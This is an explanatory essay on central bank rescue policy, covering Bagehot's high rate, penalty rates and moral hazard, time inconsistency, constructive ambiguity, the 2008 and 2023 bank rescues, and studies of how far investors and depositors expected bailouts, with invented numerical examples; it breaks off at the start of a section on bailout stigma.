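Economists usually call the high rate in Bagehot's advice a penalty rate, a term he never used. In the most-cited passage, he says it will act as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" and will turn away people who do not need a loan. He wanted the Bank to raise the rate early in the panic so that nobody could borrow out of "idle precaution" without paying for it and the reserve would last.

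Suppose two merchants are each considering borrowing £100,000 from the Bank for three months. One has debts due on Friday and will go bankrupt without the money. The other has enough cash but would feel safer with more. At 4 per cent a year the loan costs £1,000, and at 10 per cent, the rate the Bank charged in 1866, it costs £2,500. The merchant facing bankruptcy will pay either sum, but the other may well decide that feeling safer is not worth £2,500, which leaves £100,000 in the reserve for somebody who needs it.

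Bagehot's other reason for a high rate was to keep gold from leaving the country. Foreigners could exchange British money for gold and take it home, so a panic in London could coincide with a drain abroad. When both happened at once, he recommended "very large loans at very high rates". The loans would calm people at home, and the rates would give foreigners a reason to keep their money in London. Small rate increases would not be enough. Goschen calculated that shipping gold from Paris cost about half a per cent of its value. A lender earns only a quarter of the annual rate on a three-month bill, so London had to pay at least two percentage points a year more than Paris to make shipping the gold worthwhile.

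In 1866, the Bank of England kept its rate at 10 per cent for three months while the Bank of France charged 4 per cent, but according to Le Maux, London still failed to attract much gold. The economist William Newmarch argued at the time that such a rate could alarm foreign investors by making the situation look hopeless.

Neither of these reasons has much to do with how carefully a bank behaves before a crisis. Le Maux distinguishes a "retaining" interpretation, in which the high rate saves the reserve for those who need it, from a "moral-hazard" interpretation, in which the rate discourages banks from taking risks. He attributes the first to Humphrey and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the second to Robert Solow, Domanski and colleagues, and Castiglionesi and Wagner. He says Bagehot mentioned moral hazard only in passing and never connected it with the rate. Bignon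 and colleagues also find nothing in *Lombard Street* to support the moral-hazard interpretation.

They propose that the fine is instead aimed at banks that stop lending to other banks. A bank that borrows from the central bank out of caution has often done this. On their account, the high rate pushes banks to lend using what they know about each other, instead of leaving all the lending to the central bank. They concede that Bagehot made the argument only once and not very clearly. His words are about people who borrow unnecessarily, which fits the simpler reading better, though a high rate could have both effects.

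Humphrey adds several uses that Bagehot stated or implied. A high rate gives banks a reason to repay as soon as the panic ends, so the extra money does not stay in circulation. It also sends them to private lenders first, which tests their soundness. A bank that still comes to the central bank and pays more has probably failed that test, because it could not borrow in the market at the ordinary rate. This information is useful to the central bank, but revealing it can also discourage banks from asking for help early.

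The test assumes that private lenders are still lending. Le Maux objects that in a panic they may refuse everyone, leaving a sound bank with no other lender, so the high rate only makes it poorer. Market lenders may also follow the central bank's rate and raise their own, which forces the central bank to raise its rate again. Before 1844, by contrast, the Bank of England normally charged a fixed 4 per cent and did not go above 6 per cent in a crisis, a moderate policy that the economist Thomas Tooke defended.

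Most modern theorists have gone further than Tooke. Bignon and colleagues list several models in which the central bank should lend without interest. In these models a panic happens because banks fail to coordinate and stop lending to one another, so anything that makes central bank money more expensive prolongs the panic. A 2009 paper by Antoine Martin, which Le Maux discusses, defends the high rate by assuming that the central bank's reserve might run out. If the rate is low, banks that fear this will borrow before they know whether they need the money, and a high rate removes the temptation. The Bank of England faced the risk of running out in 1866, but a central bank that can create as much of its own currency as it likes has much less reason to fear it.

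### A certain rescue at a price

What Bagehot meant by the high rate does not settle what a charge for rescue can do. In the earlier example, a bank could earn a safe $10 million or follow a risky strategy that pays $20 million with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails. Suppose that the central bank now promises to rescue it every time and charges it F million dollars for doing so. The risky strategy is then worth, on average and in millions of dollars:

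0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × F = 16 − 0.2F

At F = 30 the risky strategy is worth $10 million, the same as the safe one, and at any higher charge the bank prefers the safe one. This matches the threshold for an uncertain rescue, because a bank with an even chance of free help when it fails loses $60 million half the time, or $30 million on average.

The central bank can also combine the two by rescuing the bank with probability p and charging F when it does. The risky strategy is then worth 4 + 12p − 0.2pF. With a charge of $15 million, the bank chooses the safe strategy as long as p is below two thirds, compared with one half without a charge. A central bank that finds it hard to refuse help could therefore compensate by charging more.

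Publishing the charge for a rescue has advantages over leaving banks in doubt. When banks had to guess the odds of a rescue, some guessed too high, gambled and failed. A banker who knows that help is certain and will cost $35 million can't overestimate the odds. The central bank also doesn't have to let any bank fail to show that it is serious, and if a bank gambles and loses, the charge covers part of the cost of saving it.

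Rescue charges and doubt about rescue both stop deterring a bank from taking risks when those risks are profitable enough. If the risky strategy earned $25 million instead of $20 million, the charge would have to exceed $50 million. If it earned $30 million, the charge would have to exceed $70 million, and the bank would refuse a rescue at that price because it would lose only $60 million without one.

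An interest rate is a weak way of collecting such sums. On a three-month loan of $85 million, charging one percentage point a year above the market rate, the floor in the euro area's agreement on emergency loans, adds about $212,500 in interest. To collect $30 million, the central bank would have to charge about 141 percentage points above the market rate. The figures in the example are invented, but the gap is so wide that an ordinary penalty rate probably does little to deter a banker who hopes to make millions from risky lending. The penalty rate suits Bagehot's purpose much better, because a nervous merchant who does not need a loan may give up the idea to save £1,500.

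Another problem with a larger charge is that a ruined bank may be unable to pay it. Suppose the bank has only $20 million left to pay after its gamble fails. The central bank can announce a charge of $40 million or $100 million, but it will collect only $20 million. The risky strategy is then worth 16 − 0.2 × 20, or $12 million, so the bank gambles. Refusing help does not have this problem. Much of the $60 million that the bank loses when it closes may be future profits, which are lost without anyone having to collect them.

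The central bank could try to collect the charge from those later profits, through instalments or by taking shares in the bank. But several economists have found that charging banks while they are trying to recover can make them less careful.

### Charges that increase risk

The best historical evidence on moral hazard under Bagehot's policy comes from the Bank of England's records of bad debts. Bignon and colleagues counted the customers who had brought bills to the Bank and could not make up the loss when the bills went unpaid. They found nearly 100 such accounts in the year after the panic of 1825. By 1873, after the Bank had become much more willing to lend in a panic, the sums at risk were negligible. This is hard to reconcile with Hankey's fear, if that fear implies that more generous lending leads to more bad bills.

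However, they prefer the explanation that the Bank had become stricter about the security it took and made its customers bear any loss. The records therefore show that the Bank protected itself well. They do not measure how much risk banks took with their other business, and we cannot use them to separate the effect of the high rate from that of the strict collateral rules.

Rafael Repullo's *Liquidity, Risk Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort* (2005) separates these effects in a model where a bank chooses its loans and its cash reserve, and depositors then withdraw a random amount. If the central bank lends without a penalty, the bank keeps less cash than it would without a lender of last resort, but it does not make riskier loans. Charging a penalty rate leads the bank to take more risk.

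The result depends on when the bank pays the penalty. Its owners have limited liability, so they cannot lose more than they put in. If the bank's loans turn out well, it repays the central bank with the penalty on top, but if they turn out badly, it has nothing left and pays neither the debt nor the penalty. The penalty therefore reduces the owners' gain from success without changing their loss from failure.

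Suppose a bank knows it will have to borrow $50 million from the central bank. Careful loans will bring in $70 million with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Risky loans will bring in $78 million with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The owners keep whatever remains after the bank repays the central bank.

| Interest on the $50 million | Owners' average gain from careful loans | Owners' average gain from risky loans |
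|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.9 × (70 − 51) = $17.1 million | 0.6 × (78 − 51) = $16.2 million |
| $6 million | 0.9 × (70 − 56) = $12.6 million | 0.6 × (78 − 56) = $13.2 million |

The owners choose careful loans when the interest is low and risky ones when it is high, although the risky loans bring in far less on average. In the example with the charge F, the bank paid only when its gamble failed, so the charge discouraged gambling. But in Repullo's model, the need to borrow comes from depositors' random withdrawals, which are unrelated to loan quality, so a careful bank is as likely to need help as a reckless one and more likely to be able to pay for it.

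Fabio Castiglionesi and Wolf Wagner, in *Turning Bagehot on His Head* (2012), also find that a penalty rate can make banks less careful. Le Maux traces their result to the difference between a bank that is short of cash and one that is insolvent. A penalty makes banks take more care if they always stay solvent, as the usual argument says, but it can make them take less if they may become insolvent.

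To see the reversal, suppose that care costs the bank $1 million and the charge is F. If care lowers the chance of a cash shortage by ten percentage points and the bank is solvent either way, care saves the bank 0.1 × F on average, so the bank takes care only if F is above $10 million. Now suppose that care lowers the chance of insolvency by ten percentage points, by leaving the bank short of cash instead. The owners get nothing if the bank is insolvent, but if it is only short of cash they keep a business worth, say, $20 million, minus the charge. Care is then worth 0.1 × ($20 million − F) on average. A higher charge weakens the incentive to avoid insolvency, the worse outcome, and the bank takes care only if F is below $10 million.

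A penalty rate can still improve behaviour if the banks it deters are the reckless ones. Freixas, Parigi and Rochet (2004), whose model Bignon and colleagues summarise, favour a penalty rate when the main danger is that banks do not check their borrowers properly. The penalty discourages insolvent banks from applying for loans, so a bank that has lent to bad borrowers can no longer count on central bank money to survive.

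In Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati's model in *Bank Bailouts* (2003), a clear rescue policy makes banks more careful by giving them more to lose. The central bank promises to rescue banks that fail in bad economic times. This weakens discipline somewhat, because a reckless bank that fails in a slump is also rescued, but the prospect of a longer and more profitable future can outweigh this effect.

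Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year. Each year it has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a slump, however careful it is, and another one-in-ten chance of closing for some other reason. It can expect about five more years of profits, or $50 million ignoring interest. If the central bank promises to save it in slumps, it can expect about ten years, or $100 million. The bank then gets a chance to gamble for an extra $8 million, but the gamble adds a one-in-ten chance of failing in good times, when the central bank will not help. Without the promise, the bank loses an average of $5 million in future profits by gambling, which is less than the $8 million gain, so it takes the gamble. With the promise, the average loss rises to $10 million, and the bank declines.

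This works only if the central bank can commit itself and can tell a slump from bad management, because the promise must not cover failures in good times. The commercial bank must also have future profits to protect, so one that faces fierce competition or is already close to ruin gains little from a promise that it will survive. A vague promise would have a weaker effect than a firm one, because bankers would count on fewer years of profit.

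In this example, a charge works against the promise. Suppose the central bank charges $30 million for each rescue in a slump. With one slump in ten years, this costs the bank an average of $3 million a year and reduces its expected future profits from $100 million to $70 million. The gamble then puts only $7 million at risk for a gain of $8 million, so the bank takes it. The charge doesn't reward care, because the bank cannot prevent slumps and pays the same amount however careful it has been.

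## Whether either policy is believed when the emergency comes

The examples so far rest on the assumption that a central bank carries out the policy it has chosen. But it chooses that policy in calm times and has to carry it out in a crisis, when refusing help may look far more damaging than it did before. Bankers who foresee this may ignore the policy.

### Why a refusal is hard to keep

In the earlier example, a bank chooses between a safe strategy worth $10 million and a risky one that fails one time in five and then costs it $60 million. Suppose that its failure would also do $200 million of damage to other banks and their customers, and that the central bank could prevent all of this by paying $60 million. The central bank announces that it will never pay. The argument that this will not deter the bank has four steps:

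1. If the bank believes the announcement, it chooses the safe strategy, because without a rescue the risky one is worth only $4 million.
2. If the bank gambles anyway and fails, the central bank has to choose between paying $60 million and allowing $200 million of damage. Refusing cannot undo the gamble, so paying is cheaper.
3. The bank can make this comparison before it gambles.
4. It therefore expects a rescue, values the risky strategy at $16 million and gambles.

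If the bank had believed the announcement, the central bank would have paid nothing. Instead it pays $60 million one time in five, or $12 million on average. The central bank is worse off because it is free to change its mind. This problem, called time inconsistency, makes a pledge never to rescue banks hard to believe. Economists usually trace the analysis to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott.

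The second step is the easiest to dispute. It fails if the damage is small, because a central bank would rather accept $30 million of damage than pay $60 million, so a small bank has reason to believe the refusal. Freixas's very large banks, which the rescuer always saves, are the opposite case. The step also considers only one crisis. Refusing costs an extra $140 million today but saves an average of $12 million for every later bank it deters, so the central bank would recover the cost after deterring twelve banks. A central bank that planned for later crises might therefore refuse, if it could bear the damage and the blame in the meantime.

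The argument applies to promises to refuse help. A promise to lend to a sound bank with good collateral is much easier to believe, because the central bank will want to lend when the time comes. Bagehot's rule contains both promises, and only the refusal to save unsound banks is in serious doubt. Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, point out that a central bank has to hold back when it would like to lend, while commercial banks have the opposite problem. A commercial bank that has sold a company a line of credit, meaning the right to borrow on demand, may later prefer not to lend, so the contract has to force it to.

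### Why vagueness does not avoid the problem

This argument also applies to constructive ambiguity. A central bank that has promised nothing cannot break its word, but the second and third steps do not depend on any announcement. A banker who knows that the central bank will compare $60 million with $200 million expects a rescue, whatever the central bank has or hasn't said.

Bankers who do not know these figures can learn from past rescues. Suppose they think it equally likely that the central bank saves 90 per cent of failing banks or only 30 per cent. They would first put the chance of a rescue at 60 per cent. After they see one rescue, they should raise this to 75 per cent, and after three in a row to about 88 per cent. If the central bank had refused the first bank, their estimate would have dropped to about 38 per cent, low enough to deter the bank in the example. If it refuses for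 the first time after three rescues, their estimate falls only to about 78 per cent. Repeated rescues therefore reduce the uncertainty that a vague policy creates, and a central bank that has been lenient cannot restore it with a single refusal.

Goodfriend and Lacker, both of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, conclude that a central bank can keep its policy ambiguous only by acting unpredictably. They compare this to spinning a roulette wheel before each decision and obeying it, even when the result is to let a dangerous failure go ahead. Tax authorities similarly choose at random which returns to audit, and they keep doing so because they have learned that evasion rises when they stop. But in any particular crisis, a central bank would want to ignore the wheel for the same reason it wanted to lend in the first place.

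Tax authorities also carry out so many audits that one more hardly changes anyone's estimate of the odds of being audited. Emergency loans are rare, so each one can change expectations greatly. Goodfriend and Lacker think ambiguity may even make matters worse over time, because each loan to a new kind of borrower leads similar firms to expect help and take more risk. This objection applies to the mixed strategies of Freixas and of Eijffinger and Nijskens, who assume that the rescuer can stick to its chosen odds of lending.

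### Four rejected remedies and a reputation for restraint

Commercial lenders can refuse credit convincingly because their own money is at stake. Their contracts let them withdraw a credit line when the borrower's finances deteriorate, and they do not want to lend more to an insolvent firm. Central banks have weaker reasons to refuse. If they hold good collateral, the loss falls on the deposit insurance fund or the taxpayer. People will blame them if they refuse and markets collapse, but nobody can prove that a loan they made was unnecessary. Goodfriend and Lacker examine five ways to make a central bank hold back.

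One option is to forbid the central bank to lend at all and let it offer only its "good offices" as a trusted go-between. It could inspect a troubled bank's loans for private investors or help creditors agree on new terms. But if the central bank also supervises the investors, they may fear punishment for staying out or expect leniency for joining in. Taking supervision away from the central bank would remove this pressure, but it would also remove the knowledge and contacts that make it a useful go-between.

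Another approach is to make emergency loans harder to get. Requiring good collateral protects the central bank from losses, but that leaves it little reason to refuse a loan. A different rule would require regulators to close a bank before its capital runs out, for example when capital falls to 2 per cent of assets. Regulators would have to rely on the bank's accounts, which can be slow to show how much value its loans have lost. They declared the Bank of New England insolvent only in January 1991, years after its property loans had started to go bad, and the deposit insurer soon estimated its own loss at about $2 billion.

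They reject their third candidate, constructive ambiguity, for the reasons above. They also reject extending supervision to every firm the central bank might want to save, because firms can move abroad, set up new kinds of company or use derivatives to take the same risks in another form. Supervision may also lead investors to think the government is responsible for a firm's health, which makes them more confident of a rescue.

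The remaining way to make a refusal believable is to build a reputation for it, and Goodfriend and Lacker draw on the history of American inflation to describe how this might happen. In the 1960s and 1970s, workers and firms came to expect the Federal Reserve to tolerate rising prices. It tightened policy several times but relented as unemployment rose. Under Paul Volcker it tightened again in 1981, kept policy tight through a serious recession and earned a reputation for low inflation. Goodfriend and Lacker imagine a similar path for rescues, in which generous lending leads to more frequent crises until the public accepts the consequences of refusing. The central bank would then refuse repeatedly until investors expected it to.

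This account of how a reputation might form is plausible, but it gives little help to a rescuer that has none. Inflation figures appear every month, so the public can see a central bank keeping its word, but years may pass between emergencies. That rarity, which also weakens a lottery, makes a reputation slower to build. Goodfriend and Lacker acknowledge that crises may have to become more severe before central banks change course. When they wrote in 1999, no financial crisis had yet followed a refusal by the Federal Reserve to give emergency help.

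### Restraint without a reputation

A rescuer might also hold back because it does not know how bad the crisis is. *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) starts from this problem. Its simplest model has two banks, each with a project that may need more money to finish. If only one bank is in trouble, the other can take over its project, so public money is unnecessary. If both are in trouble, only the government can help. When the first bank gets into trouble, the government cannot tell whether the second is in trouble too.

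Suppose each troubled project needs another $100 million and will then be worth $200 million. Because taxes do some economic harm, a government contribution of $100 million costs society $150 million. A private takeover yields a gain of $100 million, while a government rescue yields $50 million. The government cannot aim its help at one bank, so if the other bank is healthy, that bank still receives $100 million it does not need, at a net cost to society of $50 million.

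| When the first bank gets into trouble | If both banks are in trouble | If only one is in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Government helps at once | Saves both projects: gain of $100 million | Saves one project and wastes money on the healthy bank: no net gain |
| Government waits | Loses the first project and saves the second: gain of $50 million | Healthy bank takes over: gain of $100 million |

If the two situations are equally likely, helping at once yields $50 million on average and waiting yields $75 million. Waiting is better unless the government thinks the chance that both banks are in trouble is above two thirds.

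In a general crisis, the first bank to run short fails and the second gets help. Each bank therefore wants to hold slightly more cash than the other. If one holds $40 million, the other gains by holding $41 million, and both keep adding cash until they can finish their projects without help. Nosal and Ordoñez call this "strategic restraint". The banks end up as careful as if the government had committed to never rescuing a bank, although it has promised nothing and would save the second bank if it had to.

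This answers the time inconsistency argument without relying on willpower, because waiting is in the government's own interest. But it does little to support constructive ambiguity, because the government is uncertain while the banks understand exactly how it will behave.

The result also depends on the banks being similar. If one is so large that the others cannot take it over, the government has to save it even if it fails first. The large bank then has no reason to be careful, and smaller banks need only be slightly more careful than it is. Luck weakens the effect too, because a bank that cannot be sure of outlasting its rival gains less from holding extra cash, so banks take some care but not full care. The model also assumes that the government cannot keep a bank open with small loans while it learns more, but an emergency lending facility can do this.

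In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013), Varadarajan Chari and Patrick Kehoe propose limiting each firm's debt relative to its value before a crisis starts, so that the government would not gain by rescuing it. In their model, the threat of costly bankruptcy motivates managers to work hard. But once bankruptcies are close, a well-meaning government will want to buy up troubled firms' debts to avoid the cost, and this weakens the threat.

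In the example above, the refusal failed because the rescue cost $60 million and refusing would have caused $200 million of damage. If limits on debt reduced the damage to $40 million, the central bank would prefer to refuse, and the bank would know it. The later journal version, *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation*, finds that powers to rewrite a failing firm's contracts also help, but that the government still needs to limit firms' borrowing and tax their size.

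Under this approach, regulators need resolve before the crisis instead of during it, because they have to enforce the limits in good years, when firms find them expensive and the danger seems remote. Goodfriend and Lacker's doubts about supervision apply here as well. Still, correcting a bank that has borrowed too much while it is healthy is easier than refusing to save it when it is about to fail.

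### When a lenient rule is easier to keep

If people are unsure that a rescuer can keep a strict rule, a more generous rule may deter more risk-taking. In the model in *Rules without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019), one body writes the rule and a policymaker is responsible for applying it. The policymaker either always follows rules or follows them only when doing so is in their interest. Nobody else knows which, and the policymaker's reputation is the probability that others assign to the first type.

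Suppose that this probability is 20 per cent and the rule forbids all rescues. If bankers expect the other kind of policymaker to cover a failed bank's whole loss, they put the chance of a full rescue at 80 per cent. The risky strategy in the example is then worth $13.6 million, so the bank gambles. Now suppose that the rule lets the policymaker cover 40 per cent of the loss, which prevents most of the damage to others. The policymaker is then less tempted to cover more, and doing so would reveal that they do not keep rules. If bankers expect either kind of policymaker to stop at 40 per cent, the risky strategy is worth $8.8 million, and the bank stays safe.

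Dovis and Kirpalani find that a policymaker with a poor reputation should get the strictest rule that even an opportunistic policymaker would keep. One with a very good reputation should get a strict rule, because bankers already mostly believe it will be kept. Dovis and Kirpalani contrast this with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, which set very strict limits on rescues just after a series of rescues had damaged the regulators' reputation.

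They also examine opaque rules, under which outsiders cannot easily tell whether the policymaker has complied. Opacity helps a trusted policymaker, because people may blame an apparent breach on poor information. It hurts a policymaker with a poor reputation, who has less reason to comply when breaches are hard to detect. The same is true of rules that include an element of chance. If this is right, a rescuer must be trusted before vagueness can help it, and a new institution should start with clear rules.

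However, the result depends on who writes the rule. If policymakers choose their own, a patient rule-follower picks a strict one to prove their reliability. The case for leniency also weakens if policymakers differ in how much they want to rescue banks rather than in their ability to keep promises. A partial rescue must also be enough to save the bank. If the bank would still collapse with 40 per cent of the loss covered, the policymaker will be tempted to cover the rest.

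### Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG

American authorities had made no binding promise about rescuing investment banks before 2008. As Goodfriend and Lacker note, the Federal Reserve's emergency powers let it lend to any company that could not borrow elsewhere, but nothing obliged it to use them. Creditors had to judge from its conduct whether it would lend. In March 2008 it helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. In September the authorities let Lehman Brothers, a larger one, go bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company.

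*Dumping Russia in 1998 and Lehman ten years later* (Calvo 2009) describes the authorities' reversals over rescuing firms as "triple time inconsistency". Investors first came to expect the authorities to abandon their earlier warnings and rescue firms. The authorities then tried to regain credibility by refusing to rescue Lehman, but went back to rescuing firms when they saw the damage. Calvo notes that Lehman's collapse took the market by surprise, which suggests that investors had learned from the Bear Stearns rescue to expect help.

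Carrying out a threat that nobody believed can do as much harm as breaking a promise. By September 2008, banks had already taken risks expecting help, and refusing to rescue Lehman could not reverse those decisions. The refusal might still have been useful as a signal to others, but Calvo thinks the rescue of AIG removed that benefit. He concludes that a crisis is a bad time to build credibility. Officials should discuss the worst cases beforehand and rehearse them regularly, like fire drills.

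Nosal and Ordoñez have another explanation. They think the authorities refused to rescue Lehman partly because they did not know how widespread the trouble was and hoped another company would take Lehman over. This fits the rescue of AIG, since the authorities had learned by then that the danger was general. It fits the rescue of Bear Stearns less well, because in Nosal and Ordoñez's model the first firm to fail gets no help. Federal Reserve officials later said that Lehman lacked the collateral for a lawful loan. If so, we can learn little about the authorities' resolve from the refusal.

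The sequence also tests Goodfriend and Lacker's path to a reputation for refusing rescues. When a refusal was finally followed by a crisis, the Federal Reserve did not keep refusing, although it had kept fighting inflation under Volcker. Calvo describes a similar reversal by the International Monetary Fund. Investors expected the Fund to save Russia in 1998 because the country was "too nuke to fail". The Fund did not, and the extra interest that investors demanded from emerging economies rose above 15 percentage points on average. The Fund then gave Brazil a generous loan.

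### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

After 2008, governments tried to make refusal more believable by writing it into law. The Dodd-Frank Act set up a procedure for closing large financial firms at the expense of creditors instead of taxpayers, and European countries adopted similar rules. American law insured ordinary bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. It also let senior officials set aside the usual limits on help if a failure threatened the whole financial system.

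In March 2023, depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits exceeded the insurance limit. The authorities closed the bank, invoked the exception for threats to the financial system and protected all its depositors, but not its shareholders or bondholders. A week later, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse with government support, instead of using the closure procedure that Switzerland had prepared for its largest banks.

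*Concentrating on Bailouts* (Eufinger, Gorostiaga and Richter, 2023) concludes that Silicon Valley Bank's creditors had presumed they would be rescued, and that the rescue confirmed this. It argues that because the creditors felt safe, the bank could borrow cheaply however it invested. In the summer of 2022, the bank paid depositors an average of only 0.28 per cent. Once its bond holdings were large enough to ruin it if interest rates rose, the bank had little to lose by buying more, since the deposit insurer or the taxpayer would bear the additional loss.

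But depositors who were sure of a rescue would have had no reason to run. Many may have paid little attention to the bank until it was in trouble. The episode is better evidence that the authorities would exceed a published limit under pressure than that depositors had counted on them to do so.

Eufinger and colleagues have broader evidence on how expected rescues affect risk. They followed 3,205 American banks from 1996 to 2016 and compared years when a senator from a bank's home state sat on the Senate banking committee with years when none did. Earlier research suggested that having such a senator made help more likely. Banks that gained one shifted their lending slightly toward the types of loan they already held most of, raising each type's share by an average of 0.23 percentage points. Committee membership is an indirect measure of what bankers expect, but senators join and leave the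 committee for reasons that have little to do with any bank's loans.

After the rescues of 2023, Eufinger and colleagues judged that government guarantees for banks were more extensive than ever. American law already contained an exception for threats to the financial system, so the authorities did not break a rule when they used it. But nobody could have worked out from the law which failures would qualify. Such an exception leaves that question, the most important one, to be settled in the crisis, as constructive ambiguity does.

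### What investors and depositors believed

Bond investors lose money if a bank fails without a rescue, so the interest they demand contains information about the chance of one. Leaving aside other influences, the extra interest on a bank's debt is roughly:

chance of insolvency × (1 − chance of rescue) × loss without a rescue

If a bank has a 2 per cent chance of insolvency each year and its creditors would lose half their money without a rescue, they would charge 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points) of extra interest when the chance of rescue is 94 per cent. If that chance fell to 75 per cent, they would charge 25 basis points, although the bank would be no more likely to become insolvent.

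Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, uses this relationship to estimate how likely investors thought a rescue was. He infers default risk from the prices of options that pay out when a bank's shares fall, and takes the cost of insuring the bank's debt from credit default swaps, which pay if the bank defaults. After 2010, default risk returned to its pre-crisis level, but debt remained more expensive to insure.

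Investors could have demanded more interest because banks' assets had become riskier, but default risk should then have risen too. If investors instead thought rescues less likely, banks would have had a reason to borrow less, which lowers default risk. Falasconi uses a model of bank borrowing to separate these effects from those of stricter capital rules. He estimates that investors put the chance of a rescue at about 94 per cent before 2008. That figure fell around Lehman's collapse, reached 75 per cent as the Dodd-Frank Act took shape, and later recovered to about 85 per cent.

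The extra interest on large American banks' debt rose by 34 basis points between the years before 2008 and those after 2010. Falasconi estimates that the lower chance of rescue added 28 basis points, weaker assets added 18, and tighter capital rules subtracted 12. He also finds that banks reduced their leverage (their reliance on borrowed money) by about 3 percentage points, and that lower expectations of rescue explain about half of this reduction. This supports the first step of the time inconsistency argument, that banks take more care when they expect less help.

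*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the largest American banks. It finds that, after allowing for the risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170 per cent more to borrow from large investors after the crisis than before it. The paper fits a model of a bank's value to the accounts and market prices of six banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the estimated chance that the government would rescue an insolvent bank fell from about 95 per cent before the crisis to around 90 per cent, and later to as low as 80 per cent. On average, the model still implies an 87 per cent chance of rescue.

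Both studies find that investors came to see rescues as somewhat less likely, though still very likely. But the studies rely on similar market prices, so they may share the same errors. Investors also demand extra compensation for losses that come in bad times, so these estimates reflect more than their forecasts. Berndt told the ANU College of Business and Economics that her team's data end in 2022, so they cannot show how the 2023 rescues changed investors' minds.

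The published rules may therefore have had some effect, but far less than their wording suggests. The bank in the example gambles if the chance of rescue is above 50 per cent, so it would still gamble at 75 per cent.

Depositors' behavior gives more direct evidence about whether people act on published terms. *Implicit and Explicit Deposit Insurance and Depositor Behavior* (Atmaca, Kirschenmann and colleagues, 2023) studied the monthly accounts of more than 160,000 Belgian customers of one bank. In November 2008 Belgium raised its deposit insurance limit from €20,000 to €100,000. The state took over the bank around the same time and later sold it to a private owner.

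If depositors care about the insurance limit, an unusual number should keep balances just below it. Atmaca and colleagues found such a cluster below €100,000 even before the new limit took effect, which suggests that some customers anticipated it. The cluster almost disappeared while the state owned the bank and came back after the sale. Customers seem to have thought that the state would protect all deposits in its own bank, even above the legal limit, and that the limit mattered again under private ownership.

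They also compared deposits between €20,000 and €100,000, which the new limit covered in full for the first time, with smaller deposits that had always had full cover. The higher limit and state ownership calmed depositors, and the effect was stronger after the sale. In a later version, *Insurance and Assurance*, Ongena, Atmaca and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the new owner's financial strength. They find that depositors responded to the legal limit, though only partly, even when the state was supporting banks broadly. This counts against the view that people expect a rescue anyway and ignore the published terms. Government guarantees also worked better on customers with more trust in politics.

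## How rescue terms change the decision to ask for help

Whether a bank in trouble asks for help depends on how much further harm it would suffer from reporting the problem and how much from staying silent.

In an invented example, a bank that stays silent copes alone with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses $100 million. Silence therefore costs it $40 million on average. If it reports its trouble, others find out, and it loses $30 million in standing because lenders charge it more and customers leave. If help comes, the bank loses only another $5 million. If the central bank refuses, the bank is back to coping alone, at an average cost of $40 million. If q is the chance of help, reporting costs, in millions of dollars:

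30 + 5q + 40(1 − q) = 70 − 35q

The bank reports only if the expected cost of reporting is below $40 million, which requires the chance of help, q, to be above about 0.86. If q is 0.8, the expected cost is $42 million, so the bank keeps quiet.

If help is certain, reporting costs the bank $35 million, $5 million less than silence. If the rescuer charges more than $5 million for that help, the bank prefers silence again.

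Both thresholds depend on how bad the trouble is. If the bank's chance of coping alone fell to 0.2, silence would cost it $80 million. It would then report if it had a 40 per cent chance of free help, or pay up to $45 million for certain help. Poor terms may therefore delay a report rather than prevent it, but the trouble is harder to contain by the time the central bank learns of it.

### Hiding losses and exaggerating them

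Managers also decide how much of the bank's losses to admit. When a borrower cannot pay, the bank can lend it the money for its next instalment so that the loan still looks sound. *Preventing Zombie Lending* (Bruche and Llobet, 2012) explains that insolvent banks do this because their owners have limited liability. The owners lose nothing more if the borrower never recovers, and they may keep their bank if it does.

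*Optimal design of bank bailouts* (Aghion, Bolton and Fries, 1999) examines how rescue policy affects what bank managers disclose in the transition economies, the formerly communist countries whose banks held many bad loans. Under a harsh policy, managers lose their jobs if their bank needs rescuing, so they hide bad loans. Under a soft policy, they keep their jobs and the government covers the losses they declare, so they exaggerate those losses. Terms that depend on what the manager reports can do better than either policy.

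In a hypothetical example, two banks each started with $16 million of capital, and a bad loan is worth 20 cents on the dollar. Bank A has lost $8 million on $10 million of bad loans, so it is still solvent. Bank B has lost $32 million on $40 million of bad loans, so it is insolvent by $16 million. The government cannot tell which bank is solvent.

If the government dismisses the manager of any bank that admits it is insolvent, B's manager will hide the losses. If the government instead pays for whatever losses a bank declares, A's manager will claim to have $40 million of bad loans too.

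Now suppose that the government lets managers stay and buys the loans they declare bad, at 20 cents on the dollar for the first $10 million and 80 cents for the rest. Neither manager then gains by lying. B receives $26 million for loans worth $8 million, and the $18 million gain covers its shortfall. A receives $2 million for loans worth $2 million. If A passed off $30 million of good loans as bad, it would get only $24 million for them and lose $6 million.

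The low price on the first $10 million also saves money. At 80 cents on the dollar for every loan, A would get $8 million for its bad loans, a $6 million gift to a bank that did not need help. Bruche and Llobet propose a voluntary scheme meant to get banks to reveal their bad loans without such windfalls.

The government needs to know roughly what good and bad loans are worth, or it will set the wrong prices. Letting B's manager keep the job after losing $32 million may also make other managers less careful. And the government controls only its own treatment of the bank, so other lenders will see that B sold $40 million of bad loans and draw their own conclusions.

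### What accepting help reveals

In *Bailout Stigma*, Che, Choe and Rhee (2022) study how firms behave when others can see who accepted help. In their model, each firm has two assets of equal quality, and only the firm knows how good they are. In each of two periods, the firm has a profitable project that it can pay for only by selling an asset. The government offers to buy assets at a fixed price in the first period only, and buyers in the second period know which firms accepted.

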